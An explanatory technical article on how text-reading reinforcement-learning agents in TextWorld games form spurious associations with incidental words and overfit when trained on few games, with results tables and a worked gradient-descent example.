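# Spurious word associations in reinforcement-learning agents that read text, and why they cause overfitting when training environments are few

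## What does a text-reading agent see, do and learn from?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward when it succeeds, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Many agents take in images or sensor readings, while others read text, such as a room description, a web page or an instruction. A text-reading agent can associate an action with a word that happened to be present when the action led to a reward, such as a room's name, and neglect the words that indicate whether the action will work. If it has trained in only a few environments, it may score almost perfectly in those and badly in any new one.

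Much of the early research on this problem used text games, in which the computer prints a description and the player types a short command. *Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games* (Yuan, Côté and colleagues, 2018) gives the opening of a game in which the player has to take a coin from the launderette. The player starts in a cookhouse whose only exit is to the south, types "go south" and arrives in a study. The new description includes a remark about how familiar the room seems, followed by exits to the west and north. North leads back to the cookhouse, so the player should go west.

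### The game as a decision process

An agent playing this game receives the text as a series of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The text it receives at one step is the observation, and the command it issues, such as "go south", is the action. *Bootstrapped Q-learning with Context Relevant Observation Pruning to Generalize in Text-based Games* (Chaudhury, Kimura and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of the game that gives a reward of 1 when the agent takes the coin. An episode is one play of the game, from the first room until the agent has the coin or runs out of steps. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action based on what it has read.

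Researchers describe such a game as a partially observable Markov decision process. Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018), in *TextWorld*, write it as a list of seven items, (S, T, A, Ω, O, R, γ). S is the set of complete game states, and T gives the probability of moving from one state to another after a command. A is the set of words from which the agent builds its commands. Ω is the set of observations, and O determines which observation the agent receives in a given state. R is the reward function, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

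The process is "partially observable" because the agent never receives the state itself. The game program stores the whole map and the position of the coin, but an agent in the study gets only one paragraph about that room. The paragraph doesn't show which exit the agent has just come through, so the agent also needs its own last command to choose between west and north. Côté and colleagues give the example of a locked blue chest, where the right move depends on whether the agent picked up a blue key earlier. The same formalism covers agents built on large language models. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts these agents with models trained to give a single response, whose episodes end after one step.

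### Q-learning and the two standard agents

Q-learning trains an agent to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it issues command a in situation s and plays well afterwards. In this total, each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. If γ is 0.9, taking the coin is worth 1, the right move one step earlier is worth 0.9, and the right move nine steps earlier is worth about 0.39. Once the estimates are accurate, the agent only has to issue the command with the highest value.

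The estimates start out random. Each step of play yields a record of the situation s, the command a, the reward r and the next situation s′, from which the training program computes a target:

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

The maximum runs over all commands a′ in the next situation, and θ⁻ stands for the parameters of the agent's neural network before the current round of updates. If the step ended the episode, the target is just r. Training then changes the current parameters θ to reduce the loss, which is the average squared distance between target and estimate:

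L(θ) = E[(y − Q(s, a; θ))²]

In this way, value spreads backwards from the coin to the move before it, then to the move before that. The loss has no term for which words produced an estimate, so any feature of the text that brings Q closer to y lowers the loss.

To gather varied experience, the agent issues a random command with probability ε, which Yuan and colleagues lowered from 1 to 0.2 during training. The agent's steps are stored in a replay memory of up to 500,000 records. Each update uses a random sample of 32, because successive steps of one episode are too similar to be good training data. Even with random commands, the agent rarely reaches a coin at the end of a long chain of rooms. Yuan and colleagues therefore tried a discovery bonus, an extra reward each time the agent met an observation for the first time in that episode, such as when it entered a new room. They switched the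 bonus off for testing.

Narasimhan, Kulkarni and Barzilay (2015), in *Language Understanding for Text-based Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the agent that most of the later work took as its starting point, the LSTM-DQN. Its first part is an encoder, which turns the observation into a single vector (a list of numbers). The encoder looks up a vector for each word and passes the vectors in order through a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a network that carries information forward along a sequence. The LSTM gives one output per word, x₁ to xₙ, and the encoder averages them:

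v = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

This average includes every word, from the remark about the familiar room to the exits. The second part, the action scorer, takes v and rates each verb and each object separately. The value of "go west" is the mean of the scores for "go" and "west". Narasimhan and colleagues tested the agent in the same game worlds it had trained in. In the larger world, with a vocabulary of 1,340 words, it completed 96% of its quests, while a model that ignored word order completed 82%.

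The LSTM-DQN has no memory of earlier steps. Yuan and colleagues partly made up for this by attaching the previous command to the observation, so the agent receives a command such as "go south" along with the description. They also built a second agent, the LSTM-DRQN (R for "recurrent"), in which another LSTM replaces a layer of the action scorer and passes its internal state from one game step to the next. Text the agent read several rooms ago can therefore still affect its choice. Chaudhury and colleagues kept both designs and added an attention layer, which replaces the plain average over words with a weighted average and learns the weights.

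Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, describe how policy-gradient training of a language model works without these value estimates. The model writes its actions token by token and plays a group of whole episodes of the same task. Training makes the actions in an episode more likely if its total reward is above the average for the group and less likely if it is below, and the change is larger the further the reward is from the average. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, used this method to train an agent that calls a search engine or a Python interpreter by generating tokens.

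### TextWorld and its games

The cookhouse and the study come from TextWorld, a Python framework released by Microsoft Research in 2018 that can generate an almost unlimited supply of related games. Its generator lays out a map by a random walk, adds objects, and works out a quest that the player can complete. A grammar then turns the result into English by filling templates with randomly chosen names and phrases. Côté and colleagues provide two styles. The "house" style, which Yuan and colleagues used, produces chatty descriptions with asides such as "Isn't TextWorld just the best?" The "basic" style describes the same kind of game with almost no linguistic variety, calling rooms names like "room99" and objects names like "snack6". The generator therefore picks most of the wording in a house-style room without regard to the route.

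Yuan and colleagues designed the Coin Collector games to test exploration. The agent starts at one end of a random chain of rooms, and the coin is at the other. The coin is the only object in the world, according to TextWorld's *Coin Collector* documentation. A game's level is the length of its shortest solution. The agent combines one of two verbs ("go" and "take") with one of five objects (the four directions and "coin"). The game accepts five of the ten combinations: the four moves and "take coin". Chaudhury and colleagues enlarged the vocabulary to ten verbs and ten nouns, which makes 100 combinations.

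There are three modes:

- In easy mode the chain has no dead ends. Every room between the first and the last has one exit that leads back and one that leads on, so the right rule is to take the exit that does not reverse the last move.
- In medium mode each room on the route also has one dead-end room attached to it. The agent has to reverse its last move to get out of a dead end and then avoid entering it again.
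- In hard mode each room on the route has two dead ends, so all four directions lead somewhere.

Yuan and colleagues point out that an agent can solve the medium and hard games without a long memory of the exits it has tried. Because the maps contain no loops, the agent can try the exits in a fixed rotation, say clockwise from the one it came in by, and it will eventually reach the coin. It needs to remember only its last command, and the rule works on any map of this type, whatever the rooms are called.

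The cooking games are more complex. The agent must find the kitchen, read a recipe in a cookbook, collect the ingredients, prepare them as the recipe requires, and eat the meal. Microsoft Research's *First TextWorld Problems* (2018), the announcement of a competition built on these games, explains that the ingredients, their locations and the layout of the house change from game to game, so memorizing a procedure is not enough. In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games*, by Adhikari, Yuan and colleagues (2020), the agent earned a point for each ingredient it collected and each one it processed correctly. A mistake, such as slicing a carrot that the recipe wanted diced, ended the game. The easier games have one room and one ingredient, and the harder ones have up to six locations and three ingredients.

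### Relevant and incidental words

A token is relevant if it carries information the agent needs to choose the right action, and incidental if it has no bearing on which action succeeds. The input to an agent that has just entered the study in easy mode divides roughly as follows.

| Words in the input | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "west", "north" | Relevant | These are the available exits. |
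| "go south" (the previous command) | Relevant | It rules out north, the way back. |
| "exit", "going" | Weakly relevant | They mark the next or previous word as a direction, but every direction in the text is an exit anyway. |
| "study" | Incidental | The generator assigns room names at random. |
| "The room seems oddly familiar" | Incidental | The phrase is filler. |
| "unguarded" | Incidental | Every exit is open, whatever the adjective. |

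In the last room, the words "a coin on the floor" become relevant because the right action is now "take coin" and the exits no longer matter. The room's name, "launderette", is a borderline case. It carries information in this game because the goal places the coin there, but the words about the coin already supply that information.

Whether a word is relevant depends on the task as well as the word. Adjectives are irrelevant in Coin Collector, but in other TextWorld games a red key opens a red chest, so the colour matters. One kitchen description that Adhikari and colleagues reproduce includes raw chicken, a purple potato, a knife and a white onion, interspersed with comments like "now why would someone leave that there?" The comment is irrelevant in every game, but the onion matters if the recipe uses it.

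A spurious token association is a learned link between an incidental token and an action, such as between "study" and "go west". It is a kind of shortcut, a decision rule that works in training but fails when conditions change.

### Training games, test games and episodes

To test whether an agent has learned a general rule, researchers divide the generated games into three sets. They train the agent on the training games, periodically run it on the validation games, and keep the version that does best there. They then report that version's score on the test games, which they used for neither training nor selection. Adhikari and colleagues used 20 or 100 training games at each difficulty level, with 20 validation games and 20 test games, and checked the validation score every 1,000 episodes. Yuan and colleagues made sure that training and test games shared neither text descriptions nor solution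 routes. In the cooking games, the sets can also differ in vocabulary. The documentation for TextWorld's *The Cooking Game* describes a test set with foods that do not occur in training and new ways of preparing familiar ones.

The generalization gap is the training score minus the score on unseen games, a measure that *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adapts from supervised learning. When there are few training games, the gap can span most of the possible score range.

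The number of training episodes is usually far larger than the number of games. Adhikari and colleagues trained for 100,000 episodes, each on a game sampled from the training set. With 20 training games, that comes to about 5,000 plays of each. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the general case, in which each environment in a family has a context that is drawn at the start of an episode and stays fixed until the end. Here the context is the map together with its wording, so another episode in the same game repeats the same context.

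With more episodes, the agent tries more routes and its value estimates become more accurate. But 25 easy games with a quest length of 15 contain only about 375 rooms, and even after 100,000 episodes those rooms have the same names, filler and exits. In the game with the cookhouse, the way on from the study is always west. An agent that replays this game can collect the full reward by treating "study" as the signal to go west, and further replays will never contradict that rule. The rule fails only when the agent plays another game in which the way on from the study is in a different direction.

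## What happens when the agent is trained on only a few games?

Between 2018 and 2023, several groups tested text-reading agents on games they had not trained on. After training on a few dozen games, the agents won their training games but lost most new ones. Their networks were tiny by current standards. The largest baseline that Chaudhury and colleagues used in 2020 had about 129,000 parameters, and one training run took five or six hours on a single graphics card.

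### Scores on unseen Coin Collector games

Chaudhury and colleagues trained the LSTM-DQN and the LSTM-DRQN, each with and without an attention layer, as baselines for a method that deletes irrelevant words from the text. All the games had a quest length of 15 rooms. For each size of training set, they trained the agents with three random seeds, which set the network's initial parameters and its random moves, and tested them on 20 unseen games. The scores below are the share of those games won.

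| Mode | Training games | LSTM-DQN | LSTM-DQN with attention | LSTM-DRQN | LSTM-DRQN with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Easy | 50 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Easy | 500 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Medium | 50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Medium | 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Medium | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Hard | 50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
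| Hard | 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

Success reached 100% on the training games. When trained on 25 easy games, the best agent therefore had a generalization gap (training success minus test success) of 0.68. In medium mode, the same agent won about one of its 60 test plays after training on 50 games, 6% after 100 games, and 82% after 500.

Chaudhury and colleagues conclude that attention alone does not substantially improve generalization, but their results support this only for small training sets. The LSTM-DRQN did slightly better without attention when trained on 50 easy games, but with 500 medium games, attention raised its score from 0.25 to 0.82.

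The researchers also tested the agents on chains of 20 and 25 rooms. A rule such as "take the exit that does not reverse the last move" works at any length. After training on 500 easy games, the LSTM-DRQN with attention scored 0.90 and 0.88 on the longer chains, about the same as on 15 rooms. After training on 50 easy games, it scored 0.17 and 0.13, down from 0.47 on 15 rooms.

An agent with a low score can still choose correctly in most rooms. If it has the same chance of picking the right exit in every room and cannot recover from a wrong turn, it has to be right about 93% of the time to win 32% of 15-room games. An average of about one mistake per 15 choices is therefore enough to lose most games.

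### Test scores that fall while training scores rise

Yuan and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of games two years earlier. They trained agents on sets of 1, 2, 5, 10, 30, 50, 100 and 500 level-10 games and tested them on 10 unseen games at each of five levels, from 5 to 30. In easy mode, 500 training games were enough for both the LSTM-DQN and the LSTM-DRQN to solve level-30 games almost perfectly, although the chains in those games were three times as long as in training. With smaller training sets, the LSTM-DRQN generalized better.

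In hard mode, the average test reward began to fall after a certain number of episodes, while the training reward kept rising. The agents were getting better at the training games in ways that made them worse at new ones.

An agent can memorize these games because, as Yuan and colleagues point out, the same state always produces the same text. A hard game of level 10 has roughly 30 rooms, counting dead ends, so 500 such games have about 15,000 rooms. Every variant of the agent they tried in this setting memorized the 500 training games.

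In *Policy-based Reinforcement Learning for Generalisation in Interactive Text-based Environments*, Toledo, Buys and Shock (2023) ran the LSTM-DQN again in easy and medium mode. They trained it for 20,000 episodes on 1, 10, 100 or 500 games and tested it throughout training. With 1 or 10 games, it never did well on unseen games. In easy mode, it also lost much of its ability to play new games as training went on, so the decline is not limited to hard games.

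### The anticlockwise rule

One of the agents that could memorize 500 hard games, the LSTM-DQN with the discovery bonus, also played new ones almost perfectly, even though it has no memory beyond the previous command. To find out how, Yuan and colleagues examined every pair of consecutive commands it issued. Apart from stepping back out of dead ends, the agent always tried the exits in anticlockwise order.

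Suppose the agent issues "go east" and enters a room through its west exit. The next exit anticlockwise from west is south, so the agent goes south. If that leads to a dead end, the only exit is north, which takes the agent back into the first room through its south exit. The next exit anticlockwise is east, so the agent goes east. If that is also a dead end, the agent comes back and goes north, which must be the way forward.

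On a map without loops, the agent always returns from a dead end through the exit it has just tried. It can tell from its last command which exit that was, and the next one in the rotation is still untried. The exit leading back towards the start comes last, so the agent finds the way forward before trying it. Each room on the route takes one, three or five moves, depending on how many dead ends the agent enters first. Even a level-30 game takes no more than about 150 moves, which is within the test's limit of 200.

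The rule would fail on a map with loops. The agent could leave a room through the south exit and come back through the east one, and its last command would no longer show which exits it had tried. If four rooms formed a square, the agent could circle forever by going east, south, west and north.

An agent can win every training game either by following the anticlockwise rule or by memorizing what to do in each room. Only testing it on new games can show which of the two it has learned.

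It is uncertain how reliably training produces the anticlockwise rule. Toledo and colleagues could not reproduce the hard-mode results with the original code, and left hard mode out of their study. In Chaudhury and colleagues' experiments, the LSTM-DQN won no unseen medium games after training on 500, though the rule would have solved them. Their games had longer chains and ten times as many possible commands, which may explain part of the difference. Yuan and colleagues showed that a small network can represent a general rule, but in training it may often learn something else.

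### Training on five published games and testing on a sixth

Coin Collector games all come from one generator. In *Using reinforcement learning to learn how to play text-based games* (2018), Zelinka set a harder test with six games written by people, in which the player chooses from a list of options. The agent was another LSTM network trained with Q-learning. Zelinka trained it on five of the games and measured its reward on the sixth, shuffling the options at every step so that the agent couldn't learn to choose by position. The figures below are from a later 2018 paper, *Baselines for Reinforcement Learning in Text Games*.

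| Game left out of training | Words also found in the other games | Random play | Trained on the other five | Trained on this game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving John | 68% | −8.6 | −11.2 | 19.4 |
| Machine of Death | 56% | −10.8 | −15.1 | 15.4 |
| Cat Simulator 2016 | 79% | −0.6 | 5.7 | 19.4 |
| Star Court | 34% | −11.6 | −13.2 | −2.2 |
| The Red Hair | 92% | −11.4 | −10.0 | 19.3 |
| Transit | 73% | −10.1 | −10.2 | 19.5 |

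Almost nothing transferred. The agent did worse than random play in three games and about as well in two. It did clearly better only in Cat Simulator 2016, where it still scored far below the 19.4 it reached by training on the game itself. Network size wasn't the obstacle, since a single agent trained on all six games at once played four of them optimally and Machine of Death nearly so.

Zelinka partly blames missing vocabulary, but The Red Hair shares 92% of its words with the other games and the agent still gained little there. His more important explanation is that the games have different goals, so a good choice in one can be disastrous in another. The result is therefore weak evidence about incidental words, since his six games may have no rule in common that solves them. In Coin Collector, by contrast, a single rule solves every game of a given mode, so an agent that fails on new games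 has missed something it could have learned from its training games.

### How to read the scores

Reported test scores often understate the decline. Chaudhury and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues in hard mode, report the test score of whichever version of the agent did best on the validation games. If performance on new games peaks early and then falls, this procedure picks a version near the peak. The 0.32 after 25 easy games is thus closer to the agent's best score than to its final one. Without validation games, a developer who trained to the end could get a worse agent and would see only a perfect training score.

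The number of test games limits precision. If an agent's true success rate is p and the test has n independent games, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 20, the standard error is about 0.11, so a measured score of 0.50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.28 to 0.72. Running three seeds on the same 20 games averages out some of the random variation in training, but it doesn't make the sample of games larger. The rise from 0.32 to 0.47 between 25 and 50 easy games could therefore be chance, but the rise from 0.06 to 0.82 between 100 and 500 medium games is far too large for that. Later experiments have used bigger test sets. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes TextWorld tests on 100 unseen games, which reduces the standard error for a score of 0.50 to 0.05.

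When a game has few decisions, a good score can also be due to luck. Zelinka let a random agent play Machine of Death 10,000 times, and it finished with a positive reward in 8% of the games. He also trained several copies of his own agent to almost the same score on that game and then paraphrased the options. Some copies still scored well, but others did much worse. He recommends measuring the test score throughout training instead of relying on one finished agent.

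The generalization gap can shrink without any real improvement on new games. In QAit, a benchmark built on TextWorld, the agent explores a house to answer questions such as "Where is the can of soda?" Toledo and colleagues list the following accuracies for a standard Q-learning agent on location questions in six-room houses, with 500 unseen games as the test set.

| Training games | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
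|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Unlimited | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

From the first row to the last, the gap shrinks by nine tenths, but test accuracy rises by less than 0.10. Most of the change comes from a drop in the training score, because the agent can no longer memorize its games and hasn't found a good general strategy. The Coin Collector agents that improved with 500 games scored better on the test games themselves, which is stronger evidence than a smaller gap that they learned a general rule.

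### Larger agents in 2026

Agents built on language models start with far more knowledge of text, but training them in too few environments can still harm their performance. *Agent World Model* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to use software tools in artificial environments, then evaluated it on tests built by other groups. Training on 10 environments made the model perform much worse, and the paper gives overfitting as the likely cause. Training on 100 environments improved performance substantially, and training on 526 improved it further.

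*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separately varies the number of environments, the number of tasks, and the number of attempts at each task in each environment. It measures loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate. For an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and coding problems, the fitted curves imply that doubling the number of environments removes about 25% of the loss that adding environments can remove. The corresponding figures are about 16% for tasks and 7% for attempts.

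The comparison with text games is loose, because He and colleagues count an environment as new only if something like its tools or rules changes. A new random seed is not enough, so 500 Coin Collector games might count as variants of one environment. The finding that repeated attempts bring little benefit is the closer parallel, since a text-game agent that plays 25 games thousands of times is also making more attempts at tasks it has already seen.

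## How does an incidental word come to control an action?

In an example from Chaudhury and colleagues, the filler phrase "a typical kind of place" appears in training rooms where the right command is "go east". The agent may learn to go east whenever it reads the phrase, without learning to rely on words like "there is a door to the east". They offer this as a hypothesis, writing only that it "might occur". Their evidence is that the agents won every training game but lost many new ones, which other kinds of memorization would also produce. They did not replace the phrase and check whether the action changed. Yang and colleagues later ran this kind of test on a language-model agent and found that a meaningless tag changed its choice of tool.

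In an easy Coin Collector game, the exits and the last command always determine the correct action on the direct route to the coin. Training can still attach weight to a filler phrase, as happens in a model small enough to solve by hand.

### Two rooms, solved by hand

For example, two training rooms from different games might each have exits to the east and west. The agent should keep going in the direction it was moving when it entered, which is east in room A and west in room B. Each room's description also contains k incidental words that the other lacks.

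The model gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in its input. A positive sum means "go east" and a negative sum means "go west", so the sum corresponds to the Q-value of "go east" minus that of "go west". The target sum is +1 in room A and −1 in room B. The previous command counts as a single word, distinct from the words for the exits.

| Word | In room A's input | In room B's input |
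|---|---|---|
| Last command "go east" | Yes | No |
| Last command "go west" | No | Yes |
| Exit "east" | Yes | Yes |
| Exit "west" | Yes | Yes |
| Each of A's k incidental words | Yes | No |
| Each of B's k incidental words | No | Yes |

Call the two sums s_A and s_B. Training reduces the loss

L = ½(s_A − 1)² + ½(s_B + 1)²

by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps. At each step, a room's error is its target minus its sum. Every word in the room's input moves by η times that error, where η is the step size, and a word that occurs in both rooms receives both changes.

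All weights start at zero, so both sums are zero and the errors are +1 in room A and −1 in room B. The first step has these effects:

- The last command "go east" and A's incidental words rise to η.
- The last command "go west" and B's incidental words fall to −η.
- The exit words move by η − η = 0.

The same symmetry holds at every later step. Let u be the weight shared by the k + 1 words that occur only in room A. The exit words contribute nothing, so s_A = (k + 1)u, and each step changes u as follows:

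u ← u + η(1 − (k + 1)u)

With k = 3 and η = 0.1, u goes from 0 to 0.1, then 0.16, then 0.196. It stops changing when (k + 1)u = 1, which gives

u = 1/(k + 1)

For k = 3 this is 0.25. The words that occur only in room B end with a weight of −1/(k + 1), and the exit words stay at zero. The weights now sum to exactly the right value in both training rooms, but the last command has no more weight than any one incidental word.

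Now suppose a new game reuses room A's description, but the agent enters the room by going west. It should continue west. The last command contributes −1/(k + 1) and the k incidental words contribute k/(k + 1), so the sum is

s = (k − 1)/(k + 1)

| Incidental words per room (k) | Sum | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | West (right) |
| 1 | 0 | Tie |
| 2 | 0.33 | East (wrong) |
| 3 | 0.50 | East (wrong) |
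| 10 | 0.82 | East (wrong) |

Two incidental words are enough to make the agent go back the way it came, and with more of them the wrong action outscores the right one by a wider margin.

### Why training does not find the general rule

The general rule also fits both training rooms perfectly. It gives the last command "go east" a weight of +1, the last command "go west" a weight of −1, and every other word a weight of 0. Gradient descent doesn't find this rule because each update changes the weights of all the words in a room's input by the same amount. The last command "go east" always occurs with A's incidental words in training, so their weights always change together.

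Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, state the general result. When many sets of weights fit the data exactly, gradient descent from zero ends at the one with the smallest sum of squares:

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

Here X has one row per room and one column per word, and y holds the targets. In the example, XXᵀ has k + 3 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere, because the rooms share the two exit words. Working this out gives the same weights of ±1/(k + 1). Their squares add up to 2/(k + 1), while those of the general rule add up to 2. Spreading the weight over many words therefore gives a smaller sum of squares, and the difference grows with the number of incidental words.

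Yuan and colleagues trained their agents with Adam, a method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Wilson and colleagues give a condition under which Adam's solution is known, and the two rooms meet it, so Adam ends at the same weights as gradient descent. The two methods can reach different solutions in other problems. Wilson and colleagues constructed one in which a single feature always gives the right label and every training case also has features that no other case shares. Gradient descent made no errors on new cases as long as the two labels were not too unbalanced, whereas Adam gave every new case the same label.

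A similar result holds for a control problem with many more inputs. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied linear controllers that received 100 relevant numbers and 1,000 irrelevant ones derived from the same underlying state. With one training level, a controller could divide its weight between the two groups in any proportion and still perform optimally. For a one-step version of the problem, they proved that gradient descent cannot remove the irrelevant part. In their experiments on the full problem, the generalization gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) gives a related explanation for classifiers. If fitting all the data with the relevant features alone takes large weights, the smallest-weight solution also uses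 a spurious feature.

In the two-room model, a word the agent has never read has zero weight. If every incidental word in a new room is unfamiliar, only the last command affects the choice, and the agent chooses correctly. It can err when familiar words appear in new places. Suppose the agent enters a new room by going west, and the description contains i words from room A and j words from room B. The sum is (i − j − 1)/(k + 1), so the agent goes the wrong way if i exceeds j by two or more. Many of TextWorld's template phrases recur from game to game. With more training games, the same phrase also appears alongside different correct actions, which changes the weights of its words.

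### Phrase triggers, room lookups and replayed routes

An agent can win its training games and lose new ones through at least three kinds of memorization.

In a phrase trigger, a piece of filler pushes the agent towards the same action wherever it occurs. Chaudhury and colleagues describe this case.

In a room lookup, the room's name identifies a single training room, and the agent repeats the action that was correct there. For example, it responds to "study" with "go west". If two training games have studies that require different exits, the name alone no longer determines the correct action, and the agent has to combine it with other words in the description.

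When an agent replays a route, it identifies the game from the opening text, then issues a stored series of commands and makes little use of later text.

| Failure | Needs memory? | Expected behaviour in new games | Change of text that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase trigger | No | The agent makes the same error in many rooms that contain the phrase | Replacing the phrase changes the action |
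| Room lookup | No | The agent repeats an old action where a familiar name recurs, and is unpredictable where the name is new | Renaming the room changes the action |
| Replayed route | Yes | The agent follows an old route from the first room, and may try exits that do not exist | Changing the opening text changes later actions, while changing later rooms has little effect |

The LSTM-DQN can learn phrase triggers and room lookups, but only the LSTM-DRQN, which has memory of earlier steps, can follow a stored route by counting steps. Chaudhury and colleagues included the goal statement in every observation, so a goal that mentions a "balmy kitchen" could identify the game at each step, even for an agent without memory. That agent would still need words from the current room to determine its position on the route.

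The clearest evidence that agents replay routes comes from games with images. In *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) trained an agent with an LSTM on 500 levels of CoinRun, a platform game with a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The agent averaged 9.74 on the training levels and 7.47 on new ones, while an agent trained on unlimited levels averaged 9.14 and 9.05. On levels that both agents completed, the 500-level agent was faster by about 4.7 frames on the training levels but by only 1.5 on new ones. Episodes last 45 to 50 frames, and the differences vary widely from level to level, but this pattern is what one would expect if the 500-level agent had memorized where the hazards were.

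Bertran and colleagues also proved that when the set of training levels is finite, an agent can score highest by identifying the level and following a memorized best route. Memorizing brings no advantage in easy Coin Collector games, because the general rule already takes the shortest path. In medium and hard games, an agent that follows a general rule sometimes enters a dead end, which adds two moves. Yuan and colleagues set γ to 0.9 for agents without the discovery bonus, so each dead end multiplies the value of the coin by 0.81, a loss that an agent avoids if it remembers the route.

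An on-screen timer can help an agent follow a memorized route. Song and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where the score display and timer advance as the character does. Agents that saw only this display reached the target training reward of 5,000. Covering the display with a black rectangle in the full image raised the average test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The display therefore explains part of the failure to generalize, but test rewards remained far below 5,000.

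Memory is also necessary for playing new games well. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar, 2021) points out that an agent trained on few environments cannot be sure which environment it faces at test time. A task that was fully observable during training then becomes partially observable, and the agent may have to learn about its surroundings as it goes. It needs its history to do this, but that history can also identify a training game.

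### Value estimates give incidental words a use

In the two-room example, the last command alone could bring the loss to zero. A Q-learning agent has a harder task because it must estimate how much reward each command will bring. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) compare two levels of the platform game *Ninja*. Their opening scenes differ only in appearance, and the correct action in both is to move right. But a trained agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other, so the opening scenes have different values. The agent can fit both values by associating the background colour with the length of the level.

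The same can happen with text. With γ = 0.9 and a reward only for the coin, the right command is worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 in a room three moves before the coin and 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28 in a room twelve moves before it. If the exits and the last command are identical in the two rooms, only the incidental words distinguish them. An agent without memory then has to use those words to estimate the values correctly, even if it already chooses the right direction in both rooms. An agent with memory could count its moves instead, since all its training games have the same length.

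Raileanu and Fergus studied agents whose policy and value estimate have separate outputs but share a network. A Q-learning agent chooses its commands directly from its value estimates, so these features can affect its decisions even more easily.

The discovery bonus should weaken this effect. Yuan and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 1 for each new room and lowered γ to 0.5 when they used the bonus. In an easy game, the two rooms above then have values of about 1.88 and 2.00, so the agent gains little by telling them apart. This may be one reason agents with the bonus could learn a general rule, though Yuan and colleagues did not test that explanation.

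### How errors spread to earlier rooms

Q-learning computes its targets from its own estimates (bootstrapping). Suppose an incidental phrase raises the highest estimate in one room by 0.2. With γ = 0.9, the target for the command that leads there is too high by 0.18. If that command also has the highest estimate in its own room, the target one room earlier is too high by about 0.16. The agent then learns to predict these wrong targets from the words in the earlier rooms, which may have had no misleading associations before.

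Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, show why visiting the rooms again may not correct such errors. They use the example of a tree of seven states in which each command leads to the left or right branch and the rewards come at the ends. The states share features, so an update to one state changes the estimates for others. Every episode begins at the root, so each end state gets fewer visits than the root. Errors at the ends carry back into the targets for the root, and further visits to the root only fit those wrong targets more closely. In tests on other small problems, some runs settled on values far from the correct ones even when the learner was given every possible transition, so missing experience could not be the cause. None of these problems used text, but a phrase that occurs in many rooms is a shared feature of the same kind.

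Bootstrapping may also favour room lookups over phrase triggers. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, found that learning from bootstrapped targets easily produces networks in which updating one state has little effect on others. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) likens these updates to those of a lookup table and reports that policy-gradient updates affect other states more. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces the tendency to the start of training, when the network fits targets that do not yet reflect the overall structure of the values. A phrase trigger requires an update in one room to affect the agent's choices in another, so these findings suggest that Q-learning agents are more prone to room lookups.

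### The agent's own data

Unlike most supervised learners, a reinforcement-learning agent produces its own training examples, and it stops visiting places it does not need. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated this effect in a five-by-five grid. The agent always started in one corner during training and in another at test time, with the goal unchanged. Q-learning with occasional random moves soon found the best path from the training corner but did poorly from the new one. A version that deliberately tried less familiar moves reliably solved both. The failure came entirely from a lack of experience, because the agent stored a separate value for every square and so had no incidental features to misuse.

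Narrow experience makes incidental features look more reliable. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, built a cross-shaped grid in which the agent has to reach the centre. The four training versions each have their own starting arm and background colour. Late in training, an agent that no longer explores sees almost only the successful routes, and on those routes the colour perfectly predicts the right move. Their agent solved all four versions but failed when the background was white. If the agent also trains from the other arms in each version, each colour occurs with all four moves and no longer predicts any of them.

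More exploration has a drawback when the extra experience comes with wrong value targets. In a larger grid world, Weltevrede and colleagues found that adding random moves to the training data slightly improved scores in new environments but made the value estimates less accurate. They argue that fitting wrong targets can create new spurious associations while the added variety removes old ones.

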